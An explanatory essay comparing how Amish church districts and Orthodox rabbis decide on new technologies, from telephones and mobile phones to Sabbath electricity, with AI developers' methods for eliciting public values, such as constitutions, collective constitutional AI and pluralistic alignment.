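# How religious bodies decide on new technologies, and what AI value elicitation can learn from them

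## Value elicitation and religious rulings on technology: the background

Value elicitation is any method for finding out what people value so that a decision or a system can reflect it. Examples include an opinion poll on organ donation and a town meeting. AI companies have recently used such methods to help decide how their chatbots should behave. Religious bodies have faced a related problem for much longer. As the telephone, the electric light and the smartphone arrived, Amish congregations, rabbis, Catholic authorities and Muslim jurists had to decide whether and how their members could use them, and they already had ways of making such decisions.

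A religious body rules on what its own members may do with a machine, while an AI developer decides what a machine will do for people of every religion and none. But both have to reach a workable decision on a question nobody foresaw, among people who disagree, and give those who lose the argument some reason to accept the result.

### Why developers ask the public

When someone asks a chatbot whether to stop a dying parent's treatment, any reply, whether an answer, a list of considerations or a refusal, reflects a view about what a good response is. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, on matters that include end-of-life care, abortion and grief, according to Scientific American's *The pope is warning about AI* (2026). Developers have no agreed method for setting the values behind the replies. Users can adjust some of this behaviour, but much of the rest is a default,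 meaning what the model does when nobody has asked for anything different. *Collective alignment* (2025), a report from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says that no single set of behaviours is ever likely to suit everyone, and gives the power of defaults as a reason for seeking public input.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common training method, makes the difficulty worse. People compare possible answers to the same question, and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this fits the model to an average preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. If 60 of 100 raters like a blunt answer to some question and 40 like a gentle one, a model trained on the pooled comparisons will tend to be blunt with all 100. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment,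 and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) attributes this more to incentives than to the mathematics, because developers could design feedback methods that preserve minority views, but the pressure for a consistent, usable product favours one coherent style of response.

### Constitutions for AI systems

An AI constitution is a written statement of the values and behaviour a developer trains a model to have. The term comes from Constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In outline, the model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and revises it, and the developer then trains the model on the results. The legal scholar Nicholas Caputo, in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), compares the work of AI developers with that of judges. In a later version of the article, Caputo writes that one advantage of a constitution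 over reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is that outsiders can read and argue about the principles, whereas the choices of paid raters are opaque.

Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. *Claude's new constitution* (2026) announced a replacement that explains the company's reasons as well as its wishes. Anthropic expects a model that understands the reason for a rule to respond better in situations the rule was not written for. The company treats the document as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave, and Claude uses it to produce further training material, such as sample conversations and rankings of possible replies. Anthropic also warns that Claude may not always behave as the document describes. OpenAI describes its counterpart, the Model Spec, as an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts.

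A developer can write an AI constitution alone or gather its principles from members of the public, in which case it is called a collective constitution. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked about a thousand American adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, turned the best-supported rules into a constitution and trained a model on it. To their knowledge, no one had previously fine-tuned a language model on principles collected from the public. A model may not obey every principle it is trained on, and *C3AI* (2025) pointed out that researchers had yet to investigate how closely models trained in this way follow specific principles.

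The argument for asking the public comes largely from the philosopher Iason Gabriel, whose work Huang and colleagues draw on. People disagree about morality, so a developer cannot settle which values an AI should follow by picking the true moral theory and programming it in. Gabriel instead proposes looking for principles that people widely regard as fair, through a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. Someone who dislikes a particular principle may still accept the outcome of such a process. Huang and colleagues present their method as one attempt at it, since every participant had the same chance to speak and vote. Caputo objects that the principles most participants choose then govern everyone, which is a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues tried to limit that danger by favouring statements with support in every opinion group. The danger remains, because the same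 people can lose every time even when an equal vote treats each voter fairly.

### Pluralistic alignment

Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. Pluralistic alignment is the work of making them serve people whose values differ. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms of it. To see how they differ, suppose a parent asks a chatbot whether a twelve-year-old should have a smartphone, in a country where 60 per cent of adults would say no, 30 per cent would say yes with limits, and 10 per cent would simply say yes.

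Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of opinions the public finds acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question instead of picking one, so the parent reads the case for all three answers.

Under steerable pluralism, the model receives a perspective *a* along with the question *x* and returns an answer faithful to *a*. For example, a parent who explains that the family belongs to a strict religious community gets advice that starts from that community's commitments. However, a model can give an answer that fits a perspective without reasoning from it. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) compared how models carry out the decision policies of different organisations. It reports that in one domain, models had similar output accuracy but differed widely in how well their decision process matched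 the policy, a difference that checking the answers alone would have missed.

Distributional pluralism concerns frequencies. The model should give each answer *y* as often as some reference population *G* would give it:

P(model answers *y* to *x*) = P(a member of *G* answers *y* to *x*).

Of a hundred parents who ask, about sixty are told "no" and ten are told a plain "yes". This spread of answers is useful for simulating an opinion survey but rather odd as advice.

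Each of these definitions depends on someone's judgment. Someone has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a poorly drawn window makes weak positions look equal to strong ones. Someone has to choose which perspectives a user may steer towards, and describe them without stereotyping a community. For the distributional form, someone has to choose the population, and the model will then repeat a harmful opinion as often as that population holds it. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge all these difficulties. A better formula would not remove them, because they concern who decides and on what grounds.

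### What a decision procedure is

A decision procedure is the series of steps a body takes to get from an open question to a ruling that its members treat as settled. Differences in procedure help explain why religious bodies treat the telephone differently. The Catholic Church has no rule against owning one. Many Amish congregations keep the telephone out of the house but let several families share one in a booth outdoors. Some strictly Orthodox rabbis in Israel approve mobile phones that lack access to the internet. Clergy in all three groups worry about what phones do to family life, so differing values explain only part of the difference in outcome. A congregation of thirty households can make a rule about where a telephone stands and notice whether people follow it, but a church of more than a billion people could hardly do so. Approving an altered phone requires someone who can specify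 the alteration and whom the faithful trust to check it.

Six questions identify the parts of any such procedure. A famous example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a rule that bans vehicles from a park, can illustrate these questions. Suppose someone now rides an electric scooter through the gate.

1. Who may raise a question? Any visitor can grumble about the scooter, but perhaps only the park keeper can bring a charge. If nobody with standing complains, the question never gets an answer and scooters become normal.
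2. Who decides? A magistrate might, or the town council, or a vote of the residents.
3. How does the decider describe the technology? The scooter could be a vehicle, a toy or an aid for someone who walks with difficulty.
4. What counts as a reason? The wording of the rule does, and so may its purpose and earlier rulings about bicycles. The magistrate's own fondness for scooters does not.
5. What happens to those who disagree? The rider may appeal or campaign for a new rule, yet may have to pay the fine in the meantime.
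6. How does the body enforce a ruling, and how does it change one? Keepers patrol the paths, and the council can amend the rule next year.

How a case is described affects the ruling more than it seems to. Once a magistrate applying a rule about vehicles has called a scooter a vehicle, there is little left to argue about. Similarly, when a constitution tells a model to avoid "harmful" answers, how the model responds to a request for the lethal dose of a medicine depends largely on whether the request looks like a nurse's question or a threat to someone's life.

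Reasons matter most where existing rules don't settle a case. In Caputo's account, when several outcomes fit earlier cases equally well, a judge chooses between them on grounds such as justice or policy, then publishes reasons that guide later judges. He argues that AI alignment has the same structure. Training data take the place of precedent, unforeseen requests keep arriving, and ordinary language may never fully specify how the decision-maker should handle them. Both fields then face the question of whose values should decide such cases. The parallel is limited because a judge's published reasons bind other judges to some degree, while nothing comparable obliges a developer to treat like cases alike unless the developer builds such a practice.

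### Borrowing values and borrowing procedure

A developer could borrow a religious tradition's values or its procedures. Borrowing values means adopting what the tradition teaches, for instance by training a model to encourage a weekly day of rest. A developer can also borrow the tradition's way of making decisions without holding any particular belief about God, for example by requiring written reasons for every ruling or setting a fixed date to review old rules.

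The comparison between religious rulings and value elicitation concerns procedure. Values taken from one tradition would reach users who reject them, which is the problem that led developers to consult the public. Anthropic held talks with more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups, and says in *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) that the work "isn't about aligning our models with any one tradition's worldview". Procedures are easier to borrow. Brian Boyd's *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (2024), for example, recommends the Amish habit of deliberate choice to other communities without asking them to become Amish. But a rule about who decides usually rests on a belief about who is wise or whom God has authorised, so a secular company that copies the rule has to find another justification for it.

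### The four traditions

Islam has around two billion adherents, most of them Sunni, with a large Shia minority. No single person or office speaks for all of them. Authority lies in the Quran and in reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did, as trained jurists interpret them. Some governments appoint an official jurist, and many Shia follow a senior living scholar. Muslims share a profession of faith, daily prayer, the fast of Ramadan and the pilgrimage to Mecca, but no central body keeps a list of members.

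The Catholic Church had 1,422,144,000 members in 2024, according to figures from the Vatican-linked news agency Fides, cited in Catholic Culture's *Number of Catholics rose to 1.42 billion in 2024*. Its authority is the most centralised of the four. The pope and the bishops hold the magisterium, the Church's teaching authority, and a bishop heads each diocese. People become members through baptism and stay connected through common worship and the sacraments, though most Catholics live, work and shop among non-Catholics.

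There are about fifteen to sixteen million Jews. Orthodox Jews, a minority, regard halakha, Jewish religious law, as fully binding. Conservative Judaism, based mainly in the United States, also regards halakha as binding but is readier to let it develop. In both movements, authority comes from the Torah, the Talmud, the later legal literature, and rabbis whose learning others trust, and there is no equivalent of a pope. A rabbi whose rulings on halakha others accept is called a decisor, or *posek* in Hebrew. Shared practice also holds observant communities together physically, because people who do not drive on the Sabbath need a synagogue within walking distance and so live near one another.

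The Amish are by far the smallest group. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that there are 421,200 Amish adults and children in North America. This count covers groups who travel by horse and buggy and excludes related churches whose members drive cars. They belong to 3,285 local congregations, called church districts, which generally have 20 to 40 households and average about 128 people. Baptised members and their ordained leaders hold authority within each district, and no council governs all the Amish. Each district keeps its own Ordnung, a mostly unwritten set of rules for daily life. Kinship, shared work and a vow taken at adult baptism hold the members together. Children of Amish parents choose whether to take that vow, and Elizabethtown College estimates that 85 per cent or more join.

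## How an Amish church district decides on a technology

In an Amish district, a decision about a technology usually starts when one member begins using it. Jameson Wetmore, an engineer turned social researcher, described a typical case to the magazine UnHerd. A man gets tired of using his axe and buys a chainsaw. His neighbours may give him stern looks, but no rule forbids chainsaws, so he keeps using it. The district discusses its rules every six months, and by the next discussion enough people may own chainsaws for someone to ask whether the community wants them.

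Those rules make up the district's Ordnung, which covers clothing, carriages and leisure as well as machines. Children learn most of it by living among people who follow it, though a few communities have written theirs down. The Stevensville community's written list bans red, orange, yellow and pink clothing, according to *Six Examples of Amish Church Rules*, an article on Amish America, a website about Amish life. An Amishman from northern Indiana, quoted in the site's *How do Amish review the unwritten Ordnung?*, prefers to call the rules guidelines and thinks that writing them down would cause a lot of disputes. Under an oral code, a new invention such as a chainsaw is neither allowed nor forbidden until somebody raises it as an issue.

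### From first use to a formal question

A district typically has a bishop, two ministers and a deacon. Men and women both nominate candidates, who must be male, and the final choice is by lot. According to Elizabethtown College, each man with enough nominations (three in some communities) picks a hymnbook from a shuffled set, and the man whose book contains a slip of paper with a Bible verse takes the office. Members regard the result as God's decision.

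These leaders live among their members, so they soon hear about the chainsaw. They can ask the owner to stop using it, or they can wait. Leaders sometimes tolerate a device for a time before bringing it up for a decision, according to Amish America's *What is the Amish Ordnung?*. A district may also wait to see how the device affects another district that already has it.

Meanwhile, people discuss the technology informally. *How the Amish Let Technology in Without Letting It Take Over*, by the media scholar Lindsay Ems, draws on three years of research in Amish communities and about 30 interviews with influential members. Ems found that bishops, ministers and deacons often have more influence in these conversations than in formal proceedings. They listen to what members think and sometimes start a discussion themselves, in public or in private, which can shift opinion either way in a close-knit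 group.

Members also look beyond their own district. The historian Steven Nolt (2015), in *You hold the whole world in your hand*, lists the opinions of neighbouring districts among the main influences on a decision, along with tradition and everyday practicality. No council governs all the Amish, but the wish to stay in fellowship with nearby congregations helps keep their rules similar. The Indiana Amishman estimates that his people modernise 10 to 30 years behind the rest of America, which gives them time to see how a device has affected their non-Amish neighbours' families.

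Many technologies never reach a formal decision. In a talk that appears in Amish America's *2013 Amish Conference*, an Old Order Amishman from Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, said that changes seldom receive explicit approval and more often come in gradually, by default. His main example began in the 1970s, when the price of Lancaster farmland doubled and tripled within 15 years while Amish families kept growing. Sons who could not afford a farm went into construction or opened small shops, where horse-drawn field equipment was no use. Individuals made these changes because they had to earn a living, and the church acted as a "governor or regulator" on the pace. He added that ministers meet twice a year and discuss the Ordnung, but mostly to preserve what exists.

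Nolt describes the same period of experiment but puts less emphasis on its tendency to end in acceptance. Someone may push at a boundary for months or years, and the district may then get used to the practice or call on the person to give it up.

### The council meeting

A church district formally decides on a technology at its council meeting, which takes place two weeks before communion, in spring and autumn. In *What Happens At An Amish Communion Service?*, Rebecca Miller describes how the meeting works in her part of Holmes County, Ohio.

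The ministers meet first. They discuss any changes they might propose to the congregation, decide how to approach members who have broken rules, and make sure they agree. On the Sunday of the council meeting, the members hear long sermons that follow the Old Testament. The bishop then goes through the Ordnung aloud. He tells the members that the ministers agree on it and would like to hold communion in two weeks, and he sends the ministers round to ask each person for their *Rot*, which Miller translates as vote or council. Only baptised members take part. Nolt writes that men and women have an equal vote, and that women's opinions seem to have been decisive in some cases.

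Members whisper their answer in a more or less fixed form. The father of a member in Belle Center, Ohio, posted a loose translation of his son's words under Amish America's *Council Meeting in the Amish Church*. The son says he fully agrees with the Ordnung and wants to hold communion with all the members. He asks for help with his weaknesses, and asks anyone he has offended to tell him.

If everyone is in unity, communion goes ahead as scheduled. On the Sunday in between, members fast, pray and try to let go of grudges. If serious problems remain, the district postpones communion and may also postpone other business, such as ordaining new ministers.

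The form of the question puts a lot of pressure on dissenters. Members assent to the whole Ordnung at once, and at the same time declare that they are at peace with their neighbours. A woman who thinks the district is wrong about chainsaws has to consider whether her objection is worth delaying communion for a hundred people.

Both the Amish America articles and Miller describe the standard for approving a change as unity, but they don't say how close to unanimous a district has to be. Popular reference works sometimes say that two objections are enough to block a change. Neither Nolt nor Miller mentions such a threshold. It may be the custom in some places, but these accounts don't support treating it as a general rule.

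It is also unclear how often anyone objects. A reader commenting on Miller's article reported that someone who had attended Old Order council meetings for fifteen years had never heard anything but agreement. Members may settle their differences beforehand, or they may not feel free to raise them. The Belle Center member, again through his father, listed several other ways to be heard. Members can talk to the ministers privately, or mention a concern as they give their whispered answer. For a troublesome issue there may be a separate members' meeting, usually for heads of households, where wives presumably have less of a say. In a severe dispute, the ministers can ask the church's permission to bring in outside ministers, who interview every member and recommend a solution.

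### How much power the bishop has

Accounts of the bishop's role differ. Elizabethtown College's *Regulations* states that church leaders update the rules, "usually with input from district members", which suggests that the leaders decide what the rules say. The Lancaster speaker described change as informal and bottom-up. Both can be true on Nolt's account, because a bishop cannot decide for the church but does manage the agenda of the members' meeting. He can therefore slow a change by putting off its ratification, or let it through by ignoring it.

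If a bishop never raises a technology for discussion, an existing ban in the Ordnung stays in place, such as one on telephones in the house, but a technology nobody has ruled on, such as chainsaws, spreads. Members who feel strongly can pressure their leaders to take up a question.

*Amish Workarounds* (Ems, 2014) summarises the anthropologist Dachang Cong's study of a dispute in northern Indiana in the 1980s. Most members wanted to allow kerosene refrigerators, but some church leaders opposed them. Many of the churches adopted the refrigerators anyway. One conservative bishop lost his position, and a small group left to form a stricter community in southern Michigan. Cong thought the change succeeded because it didn't affect the most visible signs of being Amish, such as buggies, plain clothes, horses in the fields and worship at home. The refrigerators were in kitchens, where only visitors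 to the kitchen would see them.

### How a district weighs a technology

Members who want a change have to persuade everybody else, while those who want to keep the old way do not have to show that it is better. This makes an existing ban hard to lift, especially because the council meeting mostly reaffirms old customs. The need to persuade everyone has much less effect where there is no custom to reaffirm. Nolt gives the example of a district that repeats its ban on telephones in the home but never specifies how far away a shared telephone must be, so members can experiment with putting it at the end of the lane or in a workshop next to the house.

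Someone proposing a technology has to address its effect on the community more than the machine itself. One minister told Wetmore that at his council meeting they ask what an invention or a fashion would do to the Amish as a church and a community, and are wary if the effect looks bad. Peaceful Societies, an academic website, quotes the remark in its summary of Wetmore's 2007 article on Amish technology. Efficiency carries some weight, particularly in business, but it is not decisive.

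An Amish publication that Nolt quotes calls car use "hardly wrong in itself". The objection is that when every family has a car, its members drive off in different directions and lead separate lives. The sociologist Donald Kraybill, quoted in the Institute for Family Studies' *A Third Way*, similarly explains the ban on owning motor vehicles as a way to keep travel local and the community face to face. Wetmore adds that buggies discourage pride, because they look much the same and all go at 10 or 12 miles an hour, so nobody can use one to outdo the neighbours. Buggies also set the Amish apart from everyone else, and Wetmore found that districts value some technologies partly for that reason.

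Electricity from the public grid raises a different worry. Nolt explains that putting a socket in every room means accepting in advance whatever plugs into it. The Amish prefer to decide on each device first and then find a way to power it, such as batteries for a clock or propane for a refrigerator. Many carpentry shops run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine, and one minister told Wetmore that no Amish person had yet worked out how to run a television that way. Inverters are more worrying because they turn a diesel engine's output into ordinary current, which can power many devices. A district may want an inverter for an adding machine, but it could also run a computer.

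Two distinctions help districts allow part of a technology without allowing all of it. The first is between use and ownership. An Amish man may hire a driver but not own a car, and a shopkeeper may rent a building with electric lights but not install them at home. Nolt mentions that this idea extends to business partnerships. If non-Amish partners hold 51 per cent of a company, it may operate well outside the Ordnung, because the Amish partner has given up control.

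Outsiders often see this as hypocrisy. Nolt answers that the Amish chiefly fear a technology's power to make people self-sufficient, and someone who has to ask for a lift still depends on others. A businessman in northern Indiana gave Ems a more practical reason, which was that going through a trusted non-Amish person makes it harder for him to do things he thinks he should not do. The rule does seem to limit use, since a person who must find and pay a driver for every trip will probably take fewer trips. The rule is less convincing for the partnership, where the Amish owner can profit every day from equipment that his church would not let him buy.

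The second distinction is between home and workplace. Schools are the most restricted places, and most have only a clock, a stove and a hand pump. Homes come next, because children grow up there and the congregation worships there on Sundays. Restrictions are looser in the barn and the workshop, and loosest on a distant building site. The same reasoning applies to things other than machines. An Indiana bishop told Ems that he would not hang family photographs at home, since they raise the individual above the group. But his church began to allow photo identification, and he needed a passport to travel to Canada for work.

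### The Lancaster County telephone

In the early 1900s, Amish households in Lancaster County began installing telephones. There was no general ban at first, but after a series of conflicts over gossip spread by telephone, the households collectively disconnected their service in 1910. According to Nolt, the church concluded that a telephone takes conversation out of its context. The listener cannot see the speaker's face or clothes, or tell what a silence means.

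Telephones were still useful in some situations, so families began to share them. They put up booths at the ends of farm lanes or along fences, where several households could make calls and the ringing would not interrupt anyone's supper. Moving the telephone out of the house and giving it several owners resolved most of people's objections, so the district did not need to change the device itself.

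The arrangement has loosened since. Businesspeople gradually moved telephones closer to their shops, though many still accept limits that their competitors would not. Nolt cites Amish shop advertisements that give the best time to call as 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner stands by an outdoor phone. At other times callers reach an answering service. Ems draws on Diane Zimmerman Umble's history of the telephone among the Pennsylvania Amish. Umble found that people came to see the telephone less as a threat and more as a necessity for business and for reaching doctors and relatives. Other groups have changed little. The very conservative Swartzentruber Amish in upstate New York will not speak into a telephone, and ask non-Amish neighbours to make calls for them.

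### The mobile phone

Mobile phones reached the Amish through contractors who, in the early 1990s, were building houses in new developments that had no telephone lines yet. The phones seemed a small step from the business telephones that many districts already accepted. One man told Nolt that mobile phones "kind of became 'okay 2.0'".

Nolt thinks cell phones would have spread further among the Amish if they had remained simple telephones. But they gained text messaging, cameras and, especially after 2007, fast internet access. The Amish already had a firm taboo on the internet, which they associated with worldliness, television and video games. Each district had to decide whether to treat a smartphone as a telephone or an internet connection.

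Supporters of the cell phone said that it was a business tool, that people used it away from home, and that several subcontractors could share one on a site. In these ways it resembled the telephones that districts had accepted before. Critics, who included some businesspeople, replied that the resemblance was superficial, because people carried the phone into the house every evening and left it on, bringing the internet in with it. The Indiana bishop whom Ems interviewed said his church would have no problem with a phone just for calls and work, but he regarded one with a camera and internet access as "more of a toy and less of a tool for work".

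In 2014, parents in the Lancaster settlement asked an Amish businessman who had given up his own mobile phone to speak to their teenagers and young adults about the dangers. He mentioned pornography and social media, but his main argument was about privacy. He said people cannot make consistently good choices alone and need others around them to help, but nobody else can see what they are doing on a personal phone. If he was right, the phone also weakens the process by which a district would judge it. Neighbours who would hear a chainsaw and talk about it may not notice a phone that stays in a pocket for years. Ems often met people who owned a mobile phone although their church forbade it.

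Some communities responded by redesigning the phone. In one settlement that Ems studied, about 100 construction crews left for work every day and needed to make calls from the road. Several ministers wanted members to give up the mobile phones many already had, because they feared that private text messages would lead to affairs and smartphones to pornography. The solution was the black-box phone, an ordinary landline telephone with an attachment, the black box, that connects it to the mobile network. It draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter.

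The black-box phone is deliberately awkward to use. It is too bulky for a pocket, it cannot send texts or reach the internet, and the crew shares it, so the others can hear every call. The ministers hoped it would make individual mobile phones unnecessary. Ems gives no figures on how many people gave theirs up.

Nolt found that some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania use a commercial alternative to mobile phones. A box from a telephone company carries calls over the air to an old-fashioned cordless handset. People can run the box on a battery and take it to a job site, but it does not offer texts, video or a data plan. Members who had mobile phones gave them up in exchange. The districts also made a concession, since people can bring a cordless handset into the house more easily than a telephone in a booth. Nolt points out that these districts judged the telephone and the internet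 separately, although the smartphone had combined them.

Other districts have decided differently. By 2015, mobile phones had been fairly common among the Amish around Shipshewana, Indiana, for at least a decade, while large parts of the Amish world had never used them.

### Generative AI in Holmes County

By 2026 some Amish in Holmes County were using chatbots. The *New York Magazine* article *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (Erik German, 2026) describes the family of Daniel Wengerd, a minister in an Old Order church. Wengerd took part in his congregation's decisions to ban smartphones and social media and to allow electric bicycles, flip phones, solar power and religiously filtered internet access.

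Some Amish people use chatbots through technologies that these decisions still allow, mostly at work and over filtered connections. In *The Amish Are Embracing ChatGPT*, Harrison Dupré relates German's reporting that men in the area use AI to write emails, draft contracts and make spreadsheets. Ian Wengerd, whose metal-fabrication company employs about 30 people, said he would have to close if he had only a fax machine and voicemail. Lewis Wengerd, a 21-year-old who works for a concrete contractor, needed to research an excavating machine and had no computer to hand, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT on a flip phone and the chatbot answered by voice. His church bans smartphones but allows the phone he used. Rules that ban devices for their features do little to keep out a service that people can reach with an ordinary phone call.

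Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT* reports estimates from Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center, who thinks that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10 per cent of those have tried generative AI. The settlement has around 40,000 people, so his estimates imply that fewer than 2,000 of them, or under one in twenty, have tried it. These are one informed observer's guesses, and it is unclear how he counted teenagers, some of whom have easier access to smartphones than adults do. Several of the enthusiasts in German's article are cousins, so their views are weak evidence of what a typical family thinks.

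None of this coverage describes a council meeting ruling on AI. Members are trying it under rules their districts made for telephones and the internet, and decisions about earlier devices began the same way. The boundary between work and home still limits its use. John Wengerd, a 19-year-old who sells chickens and manages property, said he cannot lie in bed asking a chatbot questions because he does not have it at home. The boundary is not complete, however, since Daniel Wengerd, who insists that his church is not "just opening the door to anything", used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine's note to his wife.

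### Enforcement and shunning

Members promise to keep the Ordnung when they are baptised, usually between the ages of 17 and 21, knowing that the church may discipline them if they break it. The Ordnung does not bind teenagers who have not yet joined, and in some communities they own things that their parents may not. They are supposed to give these up at baptism.

When a member breaks a rule, the ministers first visit and ask the person to stop, or to "put away" the forbidden device. Many cases presumably end there. If the problem continues, it may go to the council meeting, and the member may confess before the church. Someone who still refuses can face excommunication, which the bishop pronounces. Other members then shun the person by limiting ordinary dealings with them, for instance by not eating at the same table.

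An excommunicated member can return at any time by confessing, and usually regains full membership after about six weeks. An Amishman who had been through this twice told Amish America that shunning is a last resort, meant to save the person's soul. Once the person repents, he said, "what is in the past stays in the past". But Ems says that the effects can be devastating. Relatives suffer too, because they may have to keep a son, a sister or a husband at a distance.

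The threat of shunning makes it much riskier to disagree after a district has ruled than before. The owner of the chainsaw risks stern looks before the ruling, but if the district forbids it and he keeps it, he may eventually lose his place at his family's table. Members therefore have a strong reason to argue early, while the question is still informal, and to comply once there is a rule.

### When a district cannot agree

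A procedure that requires unity has no easy way to deal with lasting disagreement. Sometimes families move away. An informant in northern Indiana told Ems that some had left for smaller, more remote communities where they could live under stricter rules. When a larger group is unhappy, the church may divide.

In the 1860s some Amish thought the Ordnung should be altered only with great caution, while others thought it should guide change and leave room for innovation. According to MAP Ministry, a Christian organisation's website, the churches split because a shared Ordnung was their only organisational bond, so a quarrel about it put the whole fellowship at risk. Two conservative-leaning bishops proposed a general meeting of ministers to restore unity. The meetings failed to do so, and the Old Order Amish emerged from the conservative side.

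A century later the Old Order itself divided. In the 1960s, some members in Holmes County wanted more Bible study, stricter standards for courtship, an end to tobacco use, and more open teaching about personal assurance of salvation. They formed what became the New Order Amish. In Lancaster County, a dispute over modern farm machinery contributed to a similar division in 1966. New Order churches kept the horse and buggy and plain dress, but many came to allow telephones in the home, and some allow grid electricity. The New Order is stricter than many Old Order districts about the conduct of young people but more permissive about machines. Technology was one of several causes of the split, and in Ohio it was probably not the main one.

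Both churches can remain unsettled after a separation. *Realignment and Division in the Amish Community of Allen County, Indiana* describes a split between New Order and Old Order members, over issues including rebaptism, shunning and the language of services, that left neither side fully united. The New Order church there eventually dispersed, but a milder version of its evangelical outlook survived in the Old Order and led to some reforms in young people's behaviour.

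## How Orthodox rabbis rule on electricity and Sabbath devices

Orthodox Jews have no equivalent of the Amish council meeting, and a ruling on a machine usually starts when somebody asks a rabbi about it. Members of an Israeli kibbutz once asked Rabbi Shmuel David whether they could telephone a vet on the Sabbath. An unexplained disease was killing their chickens, an important source of income, and without help they would lose nearly all of them. David allowed the call as long as they used the telephone in an unusual manner (pressing a button with the back of a finger, for example). According to Broyde and Jachter (1991), two American rabbis who surveyed the rulings on electricity, he thought that using the telephone probably broke no Sabbath law. At most it broke a law made by the rabbis, not one from the Torah, and such a law can give way to great need when someone acts in an unusual manner.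 The suffering of the chickens added to the need.

### From a question to a ruling

David was acting as a decisor, and his written, reasoned answer is called a responsum. A decisor first finds out how the device works, often from engineers. He then compares its use with the 39 categories of melakhah, the work forbidden on the Sabbath, which include kindling a fire, cooking, grinding and building. The Talmud does not mention electricity, so he has to argue from something it does mention, such as heating a metal pot. He also considers what earlier decisors wrote, how badly the person needs the device, and what observant Jews already do. Other rabbis can then adopt his responsum, narrow it or criticize it.

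Much depends on whether a prohibition is biblical or rabbinic. A biblical prohibition gives way when life is in danger, but in very few other cases. Rabbinic prohibitions have exceptions for illness, heavy loss and other serious needs, and when rabbis disagree about a rabbinic prohibition, the usual rule is to follow the lenient view.

Among Orthodox rabbis, a ruling's authority depends on reputation, not on a vote like the one the Conservative committee held on electricity in 2012. Rabbi Gil Student describes an early example, a dispute about light switches, in The Jewish Link's *How Kosher Is the Kosher Switch?*. In 1903 Yechiel Michel Epstein, who had written an influential code of law, argued that flipping a switch was only an indirect way of lighting a lamp. Tzvi Pesach Frank, the chief rabbi of Jerusalem, argued the same in 1934. A year later Shlomo Zalman Auerbach, then a young scholar,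 published a book that called flipping a switch a direct act. Chaim Ozer Grodzinski of Vilna, one of the most eminent rabbis alive, praised the book and wrote a responsum with the same conclusion. Auerbach could not overrule a chief rabbi, but later decisors overwhelmingly agreed with him.

### The grounds for forbidding electricity

Decisors found the incandescent light bulb fairly easy to classify, and nearly all agree that turning one on breaks a biblical prohibition. Maimonides, the twelfth-century codifier, had ruled that someone who heats a metal bar in order to temper it in water breaks the biblical ban on lighting a flame. An incandescent bulb also heats metal, in this case a filament, until it glows. A few decisors objected that the ban could only be rabbinic because nobody who turns on a lamp wants to change the filament, but most rejected this argument.

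A fan or a telephone has no glowing filament, and here the reasons multiply. Broyde and Jachter list seven, and their list leaves out the view that electricity is itself a kind of fire. The main grounds are:

- **Kindling a fire.** Abraham Isaac Kook, an early chief rabbi in Palestine, thought that what matters about fire is its power to light, heat and drive things, which electricity shares. Peninei Halakha's *Electricity and Electrical Appliances*, a chapter of a modern Israeli guide to halakha, points out that Kook's responsa on the subject appeared in print only in 1979, thirty years after the main debates, and are not well known.
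- **Building.** Abraham Isaiah Karelitz, whom people call the Hazon Ish after his main work, thought that completing a circuit probably counts as building. It turns a useless wire into a working one, much as someone assembles an appliance from parts.
- **Creating something new.** The Talmud forbids putting a new scent into clothes on the Sabbath. Yitzchak Schmelkes, in his work *Beit Yitzhak*, extended this to producing a new electric current. On his view the ban is rabbinic.
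- **Completing an object.** One category of melakhah is the "final blow of the hammer", the act that finishes a product and makes it useful. Some decisors say that current does this to an appliance.

Auerbach rejected the last three. People open and close a circuit all day, he argued, so closing one is no more "building" than closing a door. Switching on an appliance is just as routine, so it does not count as the final blow that finishes it, which has to be lasting or take real effort. The rabbis of the Talmud banned a few specific new creations, and in his view later rabbis cannot extend those bans into a general rule. He also dismissed the worry about sparks in the switch, because they are unintended and too small to feel.

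He concluded that "there is no prohibition to use electricity on Shabbat" unless it causes some other forbidden act, such as cooking. Yet he declined to let people use fans, except in urgent need, because he feared they would go on to turn on light bulbs. He also thought observant Jews should keep a custom that rabbis had approved almost unanimously, even though he believed it rested on mistaken premises.

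The prohibition on using electricity on the Sabbath survived so much disagreement about its basis because a rabbi who refuted one argument still had to answer the others. Auerbach rejected every argument he examined but treated the custom itself as binding. The custom also covers more than the arguments do. Observant Jews do not normally turn down a solid-state appliance, even without switching it off, although Broyde and Jachter knew of no authority who forbids this.

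### Why the reason still matters

The disagreement matters when an appliance is already running, or when a new device lacks the feature that an old ruling relied on. It makes little difference to someone who leaves every switch alone.

| Ground | Switching on a device with no filament | Raising a current that already flows |
|---|---|---|
| Kindling a fire (Kook) | Biblical prohibition | Biblical prohibition |
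| Building (Hazon Ish) | Biblical prohibition | No building takes place |
| Creating something new (Schmelkes) | Rabbinic prohibition | Probably allowed, though some decisors disagree |
| Completing an object | Biblical prohibition | Allowed, since the object is already complete |
| Custom alone (Auerbach) | Forbidden except in urgent need | Allowed if nothing heats or glows |

Speech changes the current in a hearing aid that the wearer switched on before the Sabbath. Most rabbinic authorities permit this. Kook's reasoning seems to imply a prohibition, but Peninei Halakha avoids that conclusion by treating ordinary speech as only an indirect cause of the changes inside the aid.

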